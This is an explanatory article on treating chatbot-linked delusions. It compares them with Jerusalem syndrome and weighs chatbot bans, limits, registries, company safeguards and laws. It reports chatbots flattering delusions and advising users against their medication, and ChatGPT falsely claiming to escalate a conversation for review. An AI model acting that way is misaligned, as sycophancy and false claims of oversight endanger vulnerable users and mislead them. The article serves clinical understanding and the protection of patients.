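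Removal is also not enough for everyone. The man in his thirties was still mildly manic weeks after his restriction began, and Rohan stayed in hospital for decades after leaving Jerusalem. The type III pilgrims, who needed only mild drugs, are the main evidence that removal might be enough for some people. But no patient in the table stopped using a chatbot without also receiving other treatment. The pilgrims are the only basis for expecting a chatbot user to recover within a week of stopping, and most of the chatbot users took longer.

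It is more plausible that removal helps, mainly because two of the five chatbot users cited or followed a chatbot's advice against their medication. Stopping that advice should help even if the delusion would now persist without the chatbot's agreement. There is less evidence that removal weakens a delusion directly. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied suggest that a chatbot's messages influence what the user types next, but nobody has measured what happens to the belief after the conversation ends.

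Larger studies don't show whether stopping chatbot use ends the episode. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* tabulates 35 sources, with columns for patients' vulnerabilities, the timing of their symptoms and how intensely they used AI, but none for whether they stopped or what happened next. Bergson and colleagues report no outcomes for their 28 patients.

### A trial and a registry

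Pierre and colleagues want researchers to test "digital detoxes" and to find out whether these patients need medication at all. No ethics committee would let researchers assign psychotic patients to a flattering chatbot, but a trial could give every patient ordinary psychiatric care and randomly assign half to a complete break from chatbots and half to short, supervised use. This would show whether a complete break works better than limits, which is what a family has to decide. To learn whether either works better than usual care alone, researchers would need a third group that received only that care, with a rule for stepping in if a chatbot encouraged something dangerous.

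The researchers would have to check the patients' devices for chatbot use, and measure sleep and the level of medication in the blood. Otherwise they could not tell whether a break had weakened the delusion or had only led patients to take their medication. People who did not know which group a patient was in should judge the recovery. They should also speak to relatives and repeat the interview some weeks later, since the Danish student's doctors wrongly judged that he was no longer psychotic.

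Suppose half of the patients recover within a month on limited use. The trial would then need about 170 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% with a complete break. Bergson and colleagues found 24 cases at one large medical centre in the roughly two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. At that rate, 14 such centres would need about two years to enrol 340 patients, even if every patient agreed to take part. Doctors would probably find patients faster if they routinely asked about chatbots.

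A registry would be cheaper and could start sooner. For each patient, it should record when the delusion began, when the intense chatbot use stopped, when each medicine started or stopped, and when the delusion ended. It should include people who stayed ill after stopping and people who recovered without stopping, because families and journalists are less likely to report these cases. Many patients will go back to chatbots for work or study, so a registry could also compare their relapses with those of patients who stay away. But someone may go back because they are already becoming manic, so the comparison should count only people who were well and sleeping normally for some weeks after resuming.

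Even in a registry, patients who stop using a chatbot may differ from those who continue. Return flights from Jerusalem could help avoid this problem because most tourists book them before falling ill, so the date should have little to do with how severe the illness becomes. If leaving the city speeds recovery, patients whose flights were two days after they fell ill should have recovered sooner than those whose flights were ten days after. Kfar Shaul's old records might contain enough dates to check this. The closest equivalent for chatbots is the day a company withdraws a model, which falls at a random point in each user's illness, although users can switch to another chatbot the same evening.

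## How to take a delusional user away from a chatbot

Besides getting pilgrims out of Jerusalem, the doctors at Kfar Shaul gave them psychotherapy and tried to provide company by reuniting them with their tour group or family and sometimes bringing in a priest.

A family that only takes away the chatbot copies one part of this treatment, and perhaps not the part that helped. Bar-El's team never compared patients who returned to their group with those who did not.

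A chatbot user has no tour guide to notice the first signs. The nearest equivalent is someone at home who notices that the user is still awake at three in the morning. The priest is harder to replace, because he could tell a pilgrim what their own church teaches about prophets, with an authority that no psychiatrist had. For Elena, the invented user with a theory of gravity and memory, a patient physicist might fill that role. This idea is based only on the pilgrim cases, and Bar-El's team did not report what the priests said or whether it worked.

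### Arguing with "Samson"

The American who thought he was Samson was in his forties and had paranoid schizophrenia. He had taken up weightlifting in a rehabilitation programme at home and gradually identified with the biblical strongman. He thought one of the giant stones of the Western Wall was in the wrong place and travelled to Jerusalem to move it. His attempt caused a commotion, and the police stepped in.

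At Kfar Shaul, the psychiatrist on duty told a man who believed he was Samson that he could not be, because according to the Bible Samson had never been in Jerusalem. Bar-El's team noted that this went against accepted practice. The man flew into a rage, broke a window and escaped through it. A student nurse found him at a bus stop and told him that he had proved he had qualities like Samson's and could now return to the hospital. He went back of his own accord.

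Without saying that he was Samson, the nurse acknowledged the strength he had just shown, treated the feat as finished and gave him a way to return without losing face. The psychiatrist had in effect asked him to stop being Samson first. We can't be sure this difference explains what happened, since the man might have run away from anyone that evening and calmed down by himself at the bus stop.

The story supports relatives who want to stop debating the delusion and talk instead about something both sides accept, such as the fact that he has not slept since Tuesday. It does not support telling him that he is right. The nurse needed only one sentence to get the patient back to a hospital for treatment, whereas a relative who agrees with a delusion at home may have to keep agreeing for weeks. A doctor who agrees with a delusion also risks losing the patient's trust later, because the patient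 may recover and remember what the doctor said.

A chatbot has even less reason to copy the nurse. It usually cannot check where the user is or whether anyone is waiting to help, and its flattering sentence stays in the conversation and influences later replies. Gemini 3 Pro used the nurse's method outside a hospital when it advised Lee to take his mood stabilisers so that he could keep recording glitches in the simulation.

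Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a more careful version. Their team asked the 19-year-old about his relationship with his chatbot, Noah, without debating whether Noah was right. They told him they were worried that its advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. They offered the injections as a way to avoid deciding about tablets every day, and he accepted.

### A family that gave warning

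The family of the South African who came to Jerusalem four times did not stop his trips, but their warnings to the Israeli health authorities left him little chance to act on his delusion. The man he wanted to kill seems to have been his son-in-law, whom he admired when well.

A recovered chatbot user could agree on a similar plan in advance. It would list the signs that came before the last episode, name the relative who may call the doctor, and give the doctor permission to read the chat log. Shah and Morrin suggest that relapse plans should also teach patients about safe use of AI.

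The South African's family knew when he was flying, but a relapsing user can reopen an app without anyone noticing, so the plan couldn't depend on advance warning. Relatives would do better to watch for lost sleep than for chatbot use, which they often can't see. This is an inference from one pilgrim, and nobody knows how many false alarms such a plan would cause.

### Stopping, limiting or starting afresh

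Stopping all chatbot use is the simplest rule to explain and check. It ends any advice from the chatbot against medication and removes one reason to stay up all night. Shah and Morrin compare the "no ChatGPT" rule on their patient's ward to shielding him from noise and harsh light. They acknowledge that it restricted his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but consider it justified because he was too ill to decide about chatbot use and the rule was temporary and under review. Once he was home and could reflect on his illness, the restriction continued with his consent. Relatives usually have no power to impose such a rule on an adult, so they need the person's agreement from the start.

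The main danger is that the person loses a companion. Companionship was the most common reason for chatbot use in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, at 20% of the 185 reports. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them may experience its deletion as a death. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied loved a chatbot, believed it was sentient and died by suicide while messaging it. We can't tell from this case what taking the chatbot away would have done, but the case is a good reason to ask about suicidal thoughts before removing a companion and to stay with the person afterwards.

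A ban can also lead the person to hide their chatbot use, or fail because they need the program. One person whom Stanford researchers interviewed about a delusional spiral said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." In *AI driven psychosis* (2025), a feature in the medical journal BMJ, the psychologist Laura Vowels says AI is "not going to go away". Taking away a phone also cuts its owner off from friends, so blocking the chatbot is usually better.

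Supervised reduction avoids some of these problems. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that doctors consider reducing use gradually, as they might with other behavioural addictions. The software developer in that paper had come to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies, because they so closely matched what she wished he would say. Her doctors reduced her chatbot use and gave her an antipsychotic, psychotherapy and help with sleep, and her symptoms faded over some weeks.

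But the delusional conversation can continue while use is falling. If she believed that every reply came from her husband, half an hour a day would still have given her new messages to interpret. Gradual reduction therefore makes more sense when the main problem is dependence than when the person is acutely psychotic. Someone also has to supervise the reduction, and in her case the obvious person was part of the delusion.

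A clean account, with no saved history and memory turned off, removes the weeks of replies that treated the delusion as true. There is a little indirect evidence that this helps. In the 185 reports, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, shortly after OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. However, OpenAI also acknowledged in April that an update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the number of users was growing anyway.

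A determined user can undo a reset within minutes. One person in Moore and colleagues' logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations. A reset can also erase useful information. When Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Instant the earlier conversation with Lee, its replies became safer, apparently because the history contained more evidence that he was ill.

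Limiting a chatbot to practical tasks lets people keep their jobs, but many delusional conversations began with practical tasks. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote that he came to trust AI because it had been reliable in everyday use. The limit would be easier to keep if it covered time and place as well as topic, for example by allowing help with spreadsheets at the office and no chatbot use after dinner.

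Switching to another chatbot sometimes helps, but it is risky because a user who dislikes a cautious program can easily find a more agreeable one. Allan Brooks, the Ontario man with the mathematical formula, broke free of his delusions with help from Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini may have helped mainly because his conversation with it was new and did not contain three weeks of agreement. Shah and Morrin's patient also tried the same prompt on a different model, which advised him to see a doctor. A new conversation with another chatbot may be worth suggesting to someone who already has doubts, but it could reinforce the beliefs of someone who has none.

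Replacing the chatbot's company with human company can be combined with any of these options and carries the least risk. The 19-year-old went to his support group more often as his chatbot use fell. But unlike a chatbot, a relative gets tired, disagrees and needs sleep, so one relative cannot replace it hour for hour.

During an acute episode, it is probably best for the person to stop using the chatbot completely for a while and have plenty of company, then return to limited practical use. The case for stopping completely is strongest when the chatbot is advising against treatment or keeping the person awake. If the person is sleeping, taking medication and willing to talk, an agreed limit may work better than a ban they would evade. No trial has compared these options.

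### Keeping the conversations

The 19-year-old's safety plan included deleting his chat history. Deletion makes it harder to return to the old conversation, but it can also destroy the best record of how the illness developed. The Danish student's psychiatrist learned what ChatGPT had written only because the log survived. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

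It is sensible to save a copy of the conversations and let the patient decide who may read it before deleting them from the account. Rereading the log alone at night could restart the delusion, so a doctor or trusted relative should probably keep the copy for a while. Later, going through some of it with a clinician may help the patient, as Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest.

### Advice from clinicians and support groups

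In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues still described treatment guidelines for these patients as future work. They advise doctors to ask how a patient has responded to earlier breaks from the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend structured limits on chatbot use, more sleep, less drug use and more human support. They also want families to learn the early warning signs. Tong and colleagues propose family therapy and lessons on why chatbots agree with their users. The 19-year-old had four weekly 45-minute lessons of this kind.

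This advice is clinical opinion, though much of it adapts methods that doctors already use for other psychoses. The American Psychological Association issued a guide in June 2026 for patients in general, not for people who are already delusional. According to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), the guide advises patients to verify a chatbot's advice and to limit their use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or social contact.

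Few clinicians have much experience with such cases. In early 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot had influenced. Two-thirds of the 93 who answered had not come across such a case, even through a close colleague, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. Doctors may also miss the chatbot's role. The Observer describes a British man, Jim, who was so desperate for a psychiatric assessment that he damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to take him to jail. After he entered a psychiatric hospital, months passed before anyone connected his psychosis with his long conversations with a chatbot.

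The best-known support group is the Human Line, which had about 200 members when WAER (2026) broadcast a story about it. Some members have had delusions themselves, and others are relatives or friends. Brooks, one of the moderators, told Futurism that the group is a safety net for people dealing with the aftermath and also tries to "break people out" of ongoing delusions.

According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the group's supporters use LEAP (listen, empathize, agree and partner), a method also used for other forms of psychosis. The student nurse did something similar at the bus stop. A supporter can agree that not being believed is frightening without agreeing that physicists are suppressing the user's theory. Brooks finds spiritual delusions harder to disprove than mathematical ones, which suggests that an expert's verdict would help Elena more than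 it would help someone who thinks he is a prophet.

Members of the Human Line Project's group can tell a newcomer that they once believed something similar and recovered, which a psychiatrist usually can't. But nobody has shown that joining the group speeds recovery. The 185 reports came through the project's website. Only eight mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, while most did not make the outcome clear. People whose symptoms continue may be more likely to fill in a form about harm, and the form did not ask what had helped. The moderators are people who recovered, so newcomers hear less from those who did not.

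### What companies do

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out in May 2026, is the safeguard closest to a family's warning call. An adult user of ChatGPT names another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and encourages them to reach out to the contact first. Trained reviewers then read the case, and if they agree, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for the review.

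The alert depends on signs of self-harm, so a delusion alone would not trigger it. The Danish student's parents would probably not have received an alert, because his messages were about tariffs and the stock market. A user can also remove the contact at any time, and one who has come to distrust his family might do so.

The feature can also be hard to find. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a new user saw no mention of it while setting up an account. When she asked the voice version of ChatGPT about it, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. In focus groups, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had found that people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to choose such a contact while they were thinking clearly. That preference is also the best argument for making a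 relapse plan early.

Human review may be hard to sustain at this scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Users may also believe that someone is reading when nobody is. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that this was false. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

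ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested this after a study of heavy users. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. A reminder is easy to add and may help someone who has lost track of time, but a manic person who feels no need for sleep will probably dismiss it.

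A chatbot can also avoid elaborating on the user's delusion. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* recommends that it acknowledge the user's distress, offer other explanations, avoid endorsing the belief and encourage the user to seek human help. Tests suggest that companies can train models to do much of this, although results vary widely between models. But the tests measure only the replies, and nobody has shown that better replies make delusions end sooner.

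Some Claude models can end a conversation, though Anthropic instructs Claude not to do so when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation, so ending one does little to keep them away from the chatbot. A sudden ending could also feel like rejection to a user who thinks of the chatbot as a friend. A better ending would explain why the conversation was stopping and help the user contact someone.

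Referral often means giving the user a helpline number. Stanford researchers doubt this is enough, because many people in their chat logs had repeated crises while messaging the chatbot. They suggest that crisis responders review flagged conversations. That would be closer to what happened in Jerusalem, where a guide or police officer could take a tourist to Kfar Shaul.

In late 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for all its users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks before ending the chats. Knowing how those teenagers coped would help families choose between a sudden stop and a gradual one.

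### What the law requires

The first American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide and children. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders to users that they are not talking to a human.

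These laws do little for a sleepless adult who believes he is a prophet. New York's reminder may not even contradict the delusion. The most common theme among the 102 reports of delusions in the Human Line data was that the AI was conscious, and a person can believe that while knowing it is not human.

Prosecutors have shown more interest in delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a December 2025 letter in which the US National Association of Attorneys General told leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangers the public and demanded more safeguards. The letter warns companies that states may use existing consumer protection rules against them, though it is not itself a law.

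### Two examples

Elena's sister visits in the sixth week. Elena is sleeping three hours a night, talks too fast to interrupt and says that physicists are suppressing her theory. She had severe depression in her twenties, which makes her predisposed. Daniel, another invented user, is 34 and has no psychiatric history, no relatives with mental illness and no drug use. He has hardly slept for two weeks and believes that a conscious chatbot has chosen him to announce its existence.

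Their first week should look much the same, because Daniel's clean history does not rule out the start of bipolar disorder. Type III pilgrims recovered within days, but they are the only evidence for any hope his wife might have that Daniel will recover as quickly after stopping. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports that the Danish student, whose history was just as clean, recovered only gradually after leaving hospital. The plan has not necessarily failed if Daniel is still ill on the eighth day.

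In the table, "tested" means research supports the step in psychosis or mania generally. No trial has tested any of these steps in chatbot users.

| Step | Elena | Daniel | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start talking | Her sister leaves the theory alone and talks about sleep | His wife does not debate whether the chatbot is conscious | Clinical opinion; inference from "Samson" |
| Get a diagnosis | A doctor looks for mania as well as depression | A doctor also checks for drugs and physical illness | Clinical opinion |
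| Treat the episode | Antipsychotic medication and help with sleep | The same; the pilgrims' quick recoveries are no reason to withhold it | Tested |
| Save the log | Her sister exports it with her consent | His wife does the same | Clinical opinion |
| Stop the chatbot | A complete stop, by agreement if possible, until she is sleeping and no longer deluded | The same | Clinical opinion, based on a few cases |
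| Provide company | Her sister stays; a physicist reads the theory if Elena asks | Friends visit; he talks to someone who has recovered | Inference from pilgrims; clinical opinion |
| Return to chatbots | Job applications only, in the daytime, with memory off | Work tasks at first, with fewer limits if he stays well | Clinical opinion |
| Plan for a relapse | Her sister may call the psychiatrist after two short nights | The same, with a review after a year | Clinical opinion; inference from the South African |

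If Elena refuses to see a doctor or give up the chatbot, her sister should keep visiting and ask for one small thing at a time, such as a night's sleep with the laptop in another room. She does not need to change Elena's mind about gravity first. She should call the emergency services if Elena talks about suicide, threatens someone or can no longer look after herself.
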